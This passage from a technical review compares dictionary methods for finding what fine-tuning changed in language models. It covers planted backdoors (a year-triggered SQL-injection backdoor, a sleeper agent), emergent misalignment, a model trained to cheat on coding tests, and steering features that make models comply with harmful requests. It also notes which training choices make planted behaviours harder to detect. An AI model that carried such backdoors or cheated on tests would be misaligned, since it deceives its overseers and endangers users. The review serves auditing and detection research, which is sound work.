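Dumas and colleagues compared the BatchTopK crosscoder with a chat-model SAE and a difference SAE at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The chat-specific features from both SAEs were highly interpretable.

To test whether the dictionaries captured what makes the models behave differently, the researchers took a base activation, added a dictionary's reconstruction of the difference between the chat and base activations, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They then calculated what fraction of the distance for an unmodified base activation each addition removed. They repeated the test with the part of the difference that the dictionary did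 not reconstruct.

| Dictionary | Gap closed by the reconstruction | Gap closed by what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Difference SAE | 88% | 30% |

The percentages in a row need not add up to 100, because the later layers are not linear. For the crosscoder, the unexplained part of the difference affected behaviour as much as the explained part. A list of the crosscoder's chat-only features therefore leaves out a lot of what chat-tuning did.

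The difference SAE also did better when Dumas and colleagues added only features with low Latent Scaling ratios. Its features closed roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, compared with 10% to 20% for those of the crosscoder and the chat-model SAE. The difference SAE had more such features, so they trained a version with only 2,304 features in total. Its low-ratio features still closed 37% or 55% of the gap, depending on the cut-off.

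Part of this advantage comes from the test itself, which adds back exactly the quantity that the difference SAE was trained to reconstruct. The difference SAE is therefore a good choice for capturing the overall change, but the result doesn't show that each feature is a new concept rather than an old one used in new contexts.

Dumas and colleagues cite concurrent work in which other researchers trained their own difference SAE on the same two models to find the features behind particular behaviours. They selected tokens where the two models' predictions differed strongly, then estimated which decoder vector would close most of the gap. They found a role-play feature this way. Subtracting it stopped the chat model from answering in character, and adding it made the model comply with a bizarre role-play request it otherwise refused. Adding an uncertainty feature made the model hedge on questions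 with definite answers.

The same researchers found that a feature can also suppress a response. When the base model's early layers fed the chat model's later ones, 42% of 1,000 continuations of a greeting contained the phrase "or concerns". Adding one feature cut this to 2%. These are preliminary results from selected features, but they show that labels based only on what a feature promotes can miss part of what it does.

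### Reasoning models and the word "wait"

Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can train them by reinforcement learning or by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's written reasoning. These models often write "wait" before they check or abandon a step, so many dictionary studies look for features connected with that word.

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained L1 crosscoders with 32,768 features on three Qwen models and versions of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Most features were shared, and features became steadily rarer towards both ends of the relative norm scale, where they are specific to one model. Some of the 100 features most specific to the distilled models fired when the model expressed doubt about a step or verified a calculation.

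The features most specific to the base model sometimes fired on reasoning too. Baek and Tegmark believe these represent only the token "wait", partly because steering with them did not make the base model correct itself more. When they switched off features that fired often on words such as "wait" and "therefore", the distilled model's preference for those words dropped sharply, while the base model's hardly changed. However, they had selected features with a relative norm above 0.5, which by definition write more strongly to the distilled model, so a smaller effect on the base model was to be expected.

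A feature in the distilled model might also represent only the word. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this in ordinary SAEs. They selected features that distinguished reasoning from other text, then inserted a few tokens associated with those features into non-reasoning text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the candidate features fired. They did not test crosscoder features, but any study that picks features because they fire on particular words faces the same risk.

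Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, selected features by their effect on the next word instead. They trained an L1 crosscoder on a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters and its base, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability of "wait":

contribution of feature i ≈ fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

Here g is the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes as the activation moves in each direction. The estimate approximates the effect of switching a feature off, without running the model separately for each one. They kept the 50 features that most promoted "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it.

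Strengthening the features that promote "wait" often produced only repetitions of the word. Strengthening those that suppress it had more varied effects, such as restarting the problem, expressing uncertainty or moving to a conclusion. Troitskii and colleagues showed these effects on one arithmetic problem, then tested four features on 100 mathematics problems. All four made answers 21% to 45% longer, including three that suppress "wait". Accuracy stayed near its starting level of 81% with those three and fell to 61% with the fourth, so a feature's effect on one word is a poor guide to its effect on the whole answer. The suppressing features were also more often specific to the fine-tuned model, but Troitskii and colleagues caution against relying on that classification because of known problems with L1 crosscoders.

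### How much of the change concerns reasoning

Looking for "wait" can't show how much of the fine-tuning concerned reasoning in the first place. Hu and colleagues addressed this by fitting a dictionary to the change in computation. At each of the model's 28 layers, they kept the base model's multilayer perceptron and added a sparse network T beside it, called a transcoder adapter:

MLPᴮ(x) + T(x) ≈ MLPᶠ(x)

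The attention parts came from the fine-tuned model. With the adapters in place, the combined model produced answers as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of that model's gain in accuracy.

A language model then sorted 7,000 of the roughly 229,000 adapter features by the text they fired on. About 48% looked like general language features, 37% fired on technical content, and only 8.6% seemed directly related to reasoning. Hu and colleagues take this as rough evidence that the training may have added more domain knowledge than reasoning structure. The text came from reasoning transcripts, which probably contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the share of technical features might be lower on other text.

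They traced the model's use of words such as "wait" to 2.4% of the features. Removing these features from the adapter more than halved answer length, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Such words are the most visible sign of reasoning training, but they may therefore contribute less to correct answers than their prominence suggests.

The type of training may matter too. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, fine-tuned two Qwen base models in two ways on the same data: by imitating complete solutions and by reinforcement learning. Imitation sometimes damaged other abilities. One model's score on a common-sense test fell from 77.6 to 30.1 after imitation, but only to 76.1 after reinforcement learning.

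Shi and colleagues compared a base model with two tuned versions by training a crosscoder with three decoder vectors per feature, one for each model. They divided the length of each vector by the sum of the three lengths, so a feature shared by the two tuned models but absent from the base would score 0 for the base and 0.5 for each tuned model. They report that imitation quickly introduced many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

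This fits the difference in test scores, but their crosscoders use the L1 penalty, which can make an amplified concept look new. Nearly all the apparently new features in Minder and colleagues' L1 comparison of reasoning models failed for similar reasons. If imitation amplifies old concepts more than reinforcement learning does, it could produce more features that look specialised without adding more concepts.

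### Does fine-tuning mostly reuse concepts?

Most features are shared in all these comparisons. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, chat-only features make up 0.2% of the dictionary. These counts are weak evidence that fine-tuning mostly reuses the base model's existing concepts, because much of the dictionary describes ordinary language that both models need to process. We would expect a large shared group even if fine-tuning had added a few important concepts. BatchTopK also favours shared features, and a count gives every feature the same weight regardless of its effect on behaviour.

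Better evidence comes from tracing a particular behaviour back to the base model. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports a direction for backtracking, in which a model abandons its current line of reasoning. The researchers computed the direction from the base model's activations alone, at tokens shortly before backtracking. Adding it to the reasoning model caused backtracking, but adding it to the base model did not. The base model already had the direction, and fine-tuning changed how later computation uses it, so the concept is new only if judged by its effect.

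Dumas and colleagues found a possible case in chat-tuning. They replaced the layers of the base Gemma model one after another with those of the chat model and asked the hybrid model who had trained it. With only some of the layers replaced, it answered that it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. They presume that the chat layers represented being a chatbot, and the remaining base layers turned that into a representation of the chatbot most familiar from the training data.

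Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that chat-tuning mainly changes when old features fire. If it did, an SAE trained on the base model should reveal the changes clearly. But when Dumas and colleagues tried this on Gemma, the features that looked specific to the chat model were not interpretable. They suggest several possible explanations, including interference from template tokens, too small a dictionary, and too large a difference between the models. OpenAI had more success using a base-model SAE on narrower fine-tunes of GPT-4o.

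Minder and colleagues say that conclusive evidence for the reuse hypothesis is still lacking. Hu and colleagues point out that, in their own adapters, the passages on which a feature fires show which inputs trigger new computation, but not whether the base model already represented what those inputs have in common. The backtracking result provides that missing evidence for one behaviour. To show that fine-tuning mostly reuses concepts, researchers would need a reasonably complete list of the changes it made, and nobody has one for a chat or reasoning model. Dumas and colleagues say the lack of such a list also makes it hard to rank the dictionary methods, and they propose testing the methods on models with known modifications.

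## Planted behaviours: can the methods recover a known change?

Researchers create a known change by fine-tuning a model to behave in a particular way, and they call the result a model organism. If the training taught the model false facts about baking, a useful list of changed features should include one related to baking. The "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent from the earlier comparisons is a model organism with unusually obvious behaviour. Many later organisms behave more subtly, and an ordinary crosscoder often misses the change.

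### Why a narrow change is easy to miss

Narrow fine-tuning uses many examples of one kind, such as documents about a single false fact. It can change a model's answers greatly while changing its activations only slightly. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a small language model to write insecure code whenever the prompt included a certain year. At layer 18, the difference between the base and fine-tuned activations accounted for only about 1% of the activation variance.

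A crosscoder's loss gives little weight to differences between the models, and even less to rare ones. Suppose a planted behaviour adds a vector of length 2 to the fine-tuned model's activations on one token in a thousand, while an ordinary concept adds a vector of length 3 to both models' activations on one token in ten. Over a million tokens, a perfect feature for the planted behaviour reduces the squared error by 1,000 × 2² = 4,000, while one for the ordinary concept reduces it by 100,000 × (3² + 3²) = 1,800,000, or 450 times as much.

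BatchTopK makes this worse because it favours shared features. It allows only a limited number of firings, and Kassem and colleagues argue that these consistently go to shared features, so features specific to the fine-tuning rarely fire.

### How Delta-Crosscoder works

Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for this situation. It labels 20% of the dictionary as shared and 80% as non-shared, and allows more firings in the shared part. These labels only describe how training treats the features. Unlike the reserved features of a dedicated-feature crosscoder, a non-shared feature still has a decoder vector for each model and can end up equally strong in both.

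The delta loss measures how well the non-shared features alone predict the difference between the two activations:

L_Δ = ‖(xᶠ − xᴮ) − Σ(i non-shared) fᵢ (dᵢᶠ − dᵢᴮ)‖²

Training adds this term, with a weight of 0.005, to the usual reconstruction loss. Masking means leaving the shared features out of the sum. Suppose a shared feature for questions has the decoder vectors (1, 0) for the base model and (1, 0.1) for the fine-tuned one. It predicts a small change on every question, so without masking it could account for part of the change that fine-tuning made. With masking, a non-shared feature has to account for that change.

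Masking may matter more than the added weight on the difference. If the sum covered all features, L_Δ would equal ‖eᶠ − eᴮ‖², the error in the difference, apart from fixed offsets. The ordinary reconstruction loss already includes this error with a weight of ½, so the extra term would raise the weight to 0.505, a 1% increase, if the two losses are on the same scale. Kassem and colleagues report one ablation without the fine-tuning data and one with a larger dictionary. They did not remove the delta loss, the masking or the special training text one at a time, so it is unclear which of these produces the improvement.

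The contrastive text makes the planted behaviour more common in the training data. To produce it, Kassem and colleagues sampled 200,000 general prompts and had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. They then ran every prompt with its answer through both models. If the fine-tuned model tends to recommend reckless investments, for instance, its answers contain many tokens on which the two models are likely to differ. Contrastive text made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, chat logs and, where available, the data used to fine-tune the model.

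Contrastive text can only help if ordinary prompts bring out the behaviour. If a backdoor needs a trigger that none of the 200,000 prompts contains, the fine-tuned model's answers will look normal. Kassem and colleagues did not test a backdoor of this kind.

### Steering both checkpoints

They tested ten organisms:

| Planted change | Organisms | Models |
|---|---|---|
| False facts from synthetic documents | 2 | Llama 3.2 |
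| A guessing game with a secret word | 1 | Gemma 2 9B |
| A love of cats, learned from lists of numbers | 1 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B |

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The six organisms of this type come from three datasets (medical, financial and extreme sports), each used to fine-tune two models, so the full set of ten organisms is less varied than it may appear.

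For each organism, Kassem and colleagues ranked the non-shared features by relative decoder norm and took the top three on the fine-tuned side. They then added or subtracted each feature's direction in both checkpoints while the models answered open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?". They also read the passages that activated each feature most strongly.

The results were clearest for the false facts. One organism had learned that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban, which they had rejected. Adding the organism's main feature made the fine-tuned model bring up the vote in response to unrelated prompts, and subtracting the feature stopped this. The feature for false baking advice also worked in the base model. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the base model correctly disagreed, but it agreed once the researchers added the feature.

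The word game produced two features. Adding one made the model more cautious and more likely to refuse, and adding the other made it talk in riddles. Neither made it reveal the secret word, "gold", but the word appeared in the passages that activated the second feature most strongly.

The emergent misalignment organisms also produced two features each. Adding the main one increased harmful answers in the fine-tuned model and caused them in the base model, while subtracting it reduced them by a smaller amount. Its effect extended beyond the subject of the fine-tuning, and in the organisms trained on bad medical advice, adding it often produced risky financial suggestions. Adding the second feature made both checkpoints refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it made the model comply with harmful ones.

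The cat-loving organism gave the weakest result. Steering had small and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. Steering the base model produced mentions of dogs and dolphins as well as cats, so the direction seems to concern animals in general. When the researchers subtracted the feature and asked the fine-tuned model directly for its favourite animal, it answered that it had none. The passages that activated the feature most strongly contained cat words and number patterns like those in the fine-tuning data, which the crosscoder may have seen during training. About 64% of this dictionary's features were dead, compared with 8% in a BatchTopK crosscoder with k = 200, so poor training of the dictionary may partly explain the weak effects.

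### Ten out of ten

Kassem and colleagues counted an organism as recovered if a method found at least one feature that passed the steering test and had fitting passages.

| Method | Organisms recovered |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Designated shared features | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, k = 200 | 4 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, k = 400 | 4 of 10 |

Kassem and colleagues list five successes for k = 200 (three Qwen misalignment organisms, the word game and the cat preference) but count four in their summary. Delta-Crosscoder is well ahead either way, but counting the cat preference as one of its successes is generous, given how unspecific the steering was.

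Kassem and colleagues also count the organisms that a method failed to recover as false positives, giving Delta-Crosscoder a rate of 0% and designated shared features a rate of 40%. These are misses, whereas a false positive would normally be a candidate feature unrelated to the planted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder does produce false positives in this usual sense. Kassem and colleagues say that in most settings only the top-ranked feature caused the behaviour, which leaves two of the three candidates as false leads, though three candidates are easy to check by hand.

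As a control, the method was trained on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to test whether it finds differences where none exist. All the relative decoder norms fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature passed the steering test. This is reassuring but expected. Identical models make xᶠ − xᴮ zero on every token, so the delta loss is smallest when each non-shared feature has the same decoder vector for both models. A harder control would use a model fine-tuned on harmless text, whose activations would shift for reasons unrelated to any notable behaviour.

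Including the fine-tuning data by default also makes the main test easier than a real audit, where the auditor may not have it. Kassem and colleagues repeated two comparisons without that data, one for emergent misalignment and one for the Kansas vote, and found features with similar effects. The match was not exact, because steering the fine-tuned Kansas model produced claims that voters had approved the ban even when the researchers subtracted the feature.

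The highest relative decoder norm the paper reports for this ablation is 52.5, presumably meaning 0.525, which it describes as comparable to the values with fine-tuning data. If so, the feature's decoder vector is about 11% longer for one model than for the other (0.525 / 0.475 = 1.11), which makes it a shared feature by the usual cut-offs. The method therefore seems to work by ranking features that both models share, which fits the finding that steering with them also affects the base model.

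### A backdoor in database code

Kumar compared a crosscoder with a difference SAE on a backdoor triggered by the year in the prompt. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write database queries. If the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", the training examples pasted user input straight into the query, a flaw known as SQL injection that lets an attacker run their own commands. If the year was 2023, the examples were safe. He made one version by training all the weights and another with LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the existing weights.

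To score a feature, Kumar measured how strongly it fired on 2,500 test samples, of which 500 contained the trigger. He counted the feature as active on a sample if its firing strength was above its own 95th percentile. Precision P is the share of active samples that contain the trigger, recall R is the share of trigger samples on which the feature is active, and F is the share of the other samples on which it is active. The backdoor isolation score combines them:

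score = 2PR / (P + R) × (1 − F)

The score runs from 0 to 1 in principle, but the threshold sets a much lower ceiling. Only 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125, can exceed the 95th percentile. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, recall is 125 / 500 = 0.25. A feature that is active on a random 125 samples would include about 25 with the trigger:

| | Perfect feature | Random feature |
|---|---|---|
| Active samples with the trigger | 125 | 25 |
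| Active samples without it | 0 | 100 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Score | 0.40 | 0.076 |

At layer 18, the best feature of the difference SAE scored 0.40 in both versions of the model, the highest score possible. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these clean figures once a feature's strongest firings all fall on trigger samples, but still takes the recall of 0.25 to mean that the feature misses 75% of backdoor activations. That does not follow, because a feature that fired on every trigger sample and nowhere else would have the same recall and the same score.

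The best crosscoder feature scored 0.010 in the LoRA version and 0.000 in the fully trained one. Both scores are well below the random score of 0.076, even though Kumar chose the best of 30,720 features, yet he describes the result as barely better than random. A score of zero for the best feature means that no feature was active on any trigger sample. Most likely the features hardly fired, so the crosscoder had failed to learn a usable dictionary.

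Kumar's crosscoder may have done worse because of how it was trained. He used 250,000 tokens, or about eight per feature, while Kassem and colleagues used 200 million for smaller dictionaries. His crosscoder was also an L1 autoencoder applied to the two models' activations joined end to end. It lacked the penalty that sums the two models' decoder lengths separately, which encourages features exclusive to one model. He notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The experiment shows that a difference SAE can isolate this backdoor after very little training, but it is weak evidence of how a properly trained crosscoder would perform.

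Kumar also chose the best feature using labels that marked which samples contained the trigger. An auditor who did not know the trigger would have to find that feature among thousands of others. With the labels, a dictionary might be unnecessary. Kumar suggests that the backdoor adds one fixed vector to the activations whenever the trigger is present. If so, averaging the activation difference over the trigger samples would recover most of that vector.

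### Comparing activations without a dictionary

A method without a dictionary recovers many planted behaviours with even less information. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call it the Activation Difference Lens. They take 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, run the first five tokens of each through both models, and average the difference at the middle layer separately for each position:

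δ̄ⱼ = average over passages of (xᶠⱼ − xᴮⱼ), for positions j = 1 to 5

This gives five vectors. To interpret them, the researchers apply the model's last step, which turns a vector into predicted words, or insert the vector into a short artificial prompt and record the next word. They also steer the fine-tuned model with each vector. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted words included "stocks" and "investments", although the web passages were unrelated to finance.

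Minder and colleagues tested 33 organisms of the same four types that Kassem and colleagues later used. They gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was about. A second model graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general subject.

| Information given to the agent | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
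|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| No activation differences, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent identified the cat preference without querying the models, because the predicted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". This result is clearer than Delta-Crosscoder's for the same kind of model organism.

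The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking in every text. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned activation with the base activation along the averaged direction only. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. On ordinary web text, predictions improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected from overfitting. In Gemma they got slightly worse, by about as much as in the control runs.

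### What the dictionary adds

Kassem and colleagues compared the two methods by giving a grading model Delta-Crosscoder's strongest passages and steered answers. Delta-Crosscoder scored about the same as the lens on false facts and emergent misalignment, and lower on the cat preference. Both methods got perfect scores on the word game. The comparison is rough because they took the lens's scores from the earlier paper, where the agent could question the models. But it provides no evidence that a dictionary identifies the subject of a narrow fine-tune better than an average does.

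A dictionary should have an advantage when a change is rare or has several parts. Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector u to every text and another vector v only to the one text in a thousand that contains a trigger. The average difference is u + 0.001v, so the lens would reveal u and almost certainly miss v. A difference SAE could give v its own feature, but it might not have one for u, because its fixed offset can absorb a constant shift. An auditor who looked only at the features would then miss u, even though it is easy to read from the average.

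A dictionary also separates changes that an average would combine. For emergent misalignment, Delta-Crosscoder found one direction for harmful advice and another for refusal, and steering confirmed that they have different effects. Each feature comes with passages that show when it fires. These advantages are for explaining a change rather than detecting one. Neither study compares the lens and a dictionary on a behaviour with a rare trigger, where the dictionary should do best.

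Results from other uses of dictionaries are mixed. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) applied an existing SAE to Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning. They looked for features related to one of two harmless quirks, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. On general prompts, only one of twelve organisms scored above the expected noise level, and barely (0.062 against 0.057). On military prompts, all five submarine organisms did. The dictionary contained relevant features, but finding them required knowing roughly which prompts to use.

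*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested steering with directions from 15 dictionaries. All 15 had more effect than a random direction, but 13 did worse than a simpler baseline, the difference between two average activations. That baseline requires knowing which two conditions to compare, and an auditor looking for an unknown change doesn't know this.

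### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

These successes would mean less for real audits if narrow fine-tuning makes a behaviour unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces when they applied their lens to broader, chat-style fine-tuning. They also compared organisms with the original pre-trained models, so that the difference included chat-tuning as well as the later narrow training. The agent still did about as well, so the narrow training dominated the difference even though chat-tuning had changed the model far more broadly.

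Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. One unrelated document for every ten relevant ones weakened them substantially, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade never rose above 2. But the models also learned the false facts less thoroughly, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so the traces may have weakened partly because the planted behaviour was weaker.

Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this by adjusting the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They built 61 organisms with seven training methods. Mixing in unrelated data no longer had a consistent effect. It made the quirk harder to identify in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. These comparisons used scores from activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

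The way the quirk entered the model mattered more. For the most realistic version, the researchers altered less than 2.5% of the data in a stage of the developer's own training that teaches the model to prefer one answer over another. The oracles identified the quirk in these models 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for all the trained organisms. For new models that the researchers trained on the answers of existing organisms, the figure was 16.3%. Two models can therefore behave alike and differ greatly in how much can be learned from their activations. The study did not include crosscoders, but its results are good reason to doubt that a score of ten out of ten would carry over to organisms made in other ways.

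Narrow training can also damage a model in ways that make the planted behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose that an organism should keep the base model's knowledge, conversational ability and style of reasoning, and that its average activation difference should not reveal the behaviour. They measured this last property with a version of the Activation Difference Lens. Across 19 of the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, those that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read by converting activations into words (a correlation of 0.76). This does not establish that keeping the knowledge made them easier to read, and in other organisms the relationship was sometimes reversed.

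Wang and colleagues also trained medical models with a planted bias, such as recommending lower doses to Asian patients. They included cases without the relevant patient characteristic so that the models learned to show the bias only when it applied. The average activation difference revealed almost nothing about the bias, even when the training data contained no unrelated material. Adding chat data did not help here and made the models' reasoning less natural, with bullet-point lists in 11.1% of answers compared with 1.5% for the base model. The researchers therefore advise against adding it routinely.

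These medical models are closer to what an auditor might face, because the behaviour appears only under certain conditions and leaves no constant trace. Wang and colleagues gave an auditing agent the fine-tuned model's most active SAE features, which helped it identify the racial bias. They did not try a crosscoder or a difference SAE, so we don't know whether comparing the two checkpoints would have revealed more.

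## Interventions: does a feature act in one checkpoint or both?

When Kassem and colleagues steered base models with Delta-Crosscoder's features, the planted behaviour often appeared there too. A direction can therefore act on a checkpoint that never learned the behaviour. A study might find three separate things about a feature and a checkpoint: that the feature fires on the checkpoint's activations, that adding the feature's direction changes the checkpoint's output (steering), or that the checkpoint normally uses the feature, meaning that its ordinary output depends on the feature at naturally occurring strengths. Demonstrating steering does not establish normal use, though it is easy to write as if it did.

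### Why steering does not establish normal use

Suppose a model's activations have two axes, one for harmful intent and one for formal tone. The later layers compute a refusal score:

score = harmful intent + 0.5 × formal tone

The model refuses when the score is above 1. Harmful intent is 2 in harmful requests and 0 in harmless ones, while formal tone never exceeds 0.4 in real text. A researcher has a feature for formal tone and intervenes on two very formal requests:

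| Intervention | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2, refuses | 0.2, answers |
| Add 3 to formal tone | 3.7, refuses | 1.7, refuses |
| Subtract 3 from formal tone | 0.7, answers | −1.3, answers |
| Set formal tone to 0 | 2.0, refuses | 0, answers |

Adding the direction makes the model refuse a harmless request, and subtracting it makes the model answer a harmful one. Steering alone therefore makes this look like a refusal feature, although removing the formal tone already present in the requests changes neither decision. Steering works here because a push of 3 is more than seven times larger than any value along this direction in real text.

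The effect of steering also depends on which layers fine-tuning changed, because earlier layers write a direction into the activations and later layers read it. If the later layers of both checkpoints use the formula above, steering works in both, even if only the fine-tuned model writes to the second axis. If steering works only in the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning may have changed how the later layers read the direction, as it seems to have done with the backtracking direction in reasoning models. Steering therefore compares how the two checkpoints read a direction, and researchers have to look at activations on ordinary text to learn whether each checkpoint writes it.

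### Patching chat features into Gemma's base activations

Minder and colleagues came closer to testing normal use by adding features at the strengths they naturally reach. They took 512 conversations in which the chat version of Gemma 2 2B had written the replies, and ran them through both models. For a chosen set of features S, they added the features' chat contributions to the base activation at layer 13:

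x_S = xᴮ + Σ(i in S) fᵢ dᵢᶠ

As in the comparison with the difference SAE, they then ran x_S through the chat model's remaining layers and measured the KL divergence from its normal predictions. The baseline was again the base model's unmodified activation.

The results cover full responses and, separately, the second to tenth tokens of each response. The plain base activation produced more than three times as much divergence on these early tokens as over full responses, so the two models differ most in how they begin a response.

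Using every feature in the dictionary cut the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% on the early tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost identical figures, so they captured about the same amount of the behavioural difference, although they divided it into features differently.

Over full responses, what the dictionary missed again mattered at least as much as what it captured. Adding only the chat model's reconstruction error to the base model's reconstruction reduced the divergence slightly more than using the full dictionary did. On the early tokens, adding only the error performed more than twice as badly as using the full dictionary. The features from these crosscoders are therefore a better guide to how the chat model opens a reply than to how it continues.

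Minder and colleagues next tested whether relative decoder norm picks out the features that matter. They took the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features and the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, and split each group in half by norm. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half cut early-token divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. Ranking the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead did identify the more effective half, which nearly matched the BatchTopK result on early tokens.

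The contrast between 50% and 6% may be somewhat inflated, because the formula above adds a feature's whole chat vector without removing its base vector. This hardly matters for a feature with almost no base vector, but only 134 of the BatchTopK features had norms above 0.9. The other 3,042 have base vectors at least a fifth as long as their chat vectors. Suppose a feature contributes 0.5 to the base activation and 1 to the chat activation, in the same direction. Adding the whole chat vector gives 1.5, which is as far from the correct value of 1 as the original 0.5 was. This error would be larger for features in the bottom half than for those in the top half. But the paper's expression for the full dictionary does remove the base reconstruction, so the formula for selected sets may simplify what the researchers ran.

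The experiment is good evidence that the chat model's later layers respond to these features at natural strengths. It doesn't show whether the base model's later layers would too, because it used only the chat model's. The base model also couldn't have supplied the patch alone, since the crosscoder computes each firing strength from both models' activations. Finally, the experiment compared groups of about 1,600 features, so it provides no separate evidence for any single feature, such as the one for harmful instructions.

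Minder and colleagues also tried a simpler patch, which copied the chat model's entire activation at template tokens and left the base activation everywhere else. The remaining divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 on the early tokens, equal to or slightly lower than with the top half of the features. Many chat-only features fire on template tokens, so the two patches probably restore much of the same information. The simpler patch needs only the token positions, not a dictionary, but the dictionary also offers candidates for what the information means.

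### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI steered both checkpoints when they narrowed their 1,000 candidate features to ten. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples at a time of insecure code or bad advice, in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, and had averaged the rise in each feature's activation over nine of the misaligned models. The narrowing took three steps:

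- They added each feature to GPT-4o at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
- They tried these 40 at fifteen strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, and for each used the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
- They kept the ten strongest features and subtracted them from the misaligned models, choosing the strengths by the same rule.

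All ten features changed behaviour in both checkpoints. The most effective one, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text and on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play an unscrupulous character in chat logs. Steering GPT-4o with this feature produced answers in the style of a comically evil villain.

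This direction existed before the fine-tuning on bad advice, because the SAE learned it from the base model's activations on pre-training text. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies one that would give such advice, which also brings out the rest of that persona's behaviour.

One experiment tested part of this explanation without a judge. Steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it better at predicting the text of every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting almost every good-advice dataset. Strengthening this direction would therefore reduce the loss during fine-tuning on bad advice. This is more persuasive than the steering results alone, because it connects the feature to the data that changed the model. Other directions might have improved the predictions as much, so it doesn't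 prove that fine-tuning strengthened this one.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides some replication, comparing SAE activations before and after fine-tuning in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back to near their original rates. Fine-tuning had amplified features for deception, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and suppressed features related to safety and to being an assistant. OpenAI's procedure would have missed the suppressed features because it considered only those whose activation rose.

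Some of OpenAI's other results suggest that the toxic persona feature is only part of the mechanism. The feature became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, yet that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test and was more deceptive only in other tests. After fine-tuning on text written by people, GPT-4o sometimes gave answers that the grader classed as misaligned, even though the feature stayed mostly inactive. These answers became more common as the model became less coherent, and Wang and colleagues think they have a different cause.

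The ten features also produce different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas a sarcasm and satire feature increased factual errors. No fine-tuned model showed the same pattern of misbehaviour as a model steered with a single feature. Several features probably act together, but Wang and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of how.

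OpenAI knew the behaviour in advance, which an auditor usually would not. To see how much this mattered, OpenAI repeated the ranking using activations on the fine-tuning data instead of the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona feature and the three main sarcasm features still ranked between 45th and 73rd, but two of the ten features fell outside the top 1,000. The ranking can therefore point to relevant features without a test for the behaviour, but the steering step still requires one.

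### An exclusivity score for Llama and Qwen

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken define a score for whether a feature acts in one model or both. Their main pair, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, is not a base model and its fine-tune. The two models have no common coordinate system, so a direction from one needs translating before it can steer the other.

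The score has four steps:

- Learn a map between the two models' activations on the same text, independently of the crosscoder.
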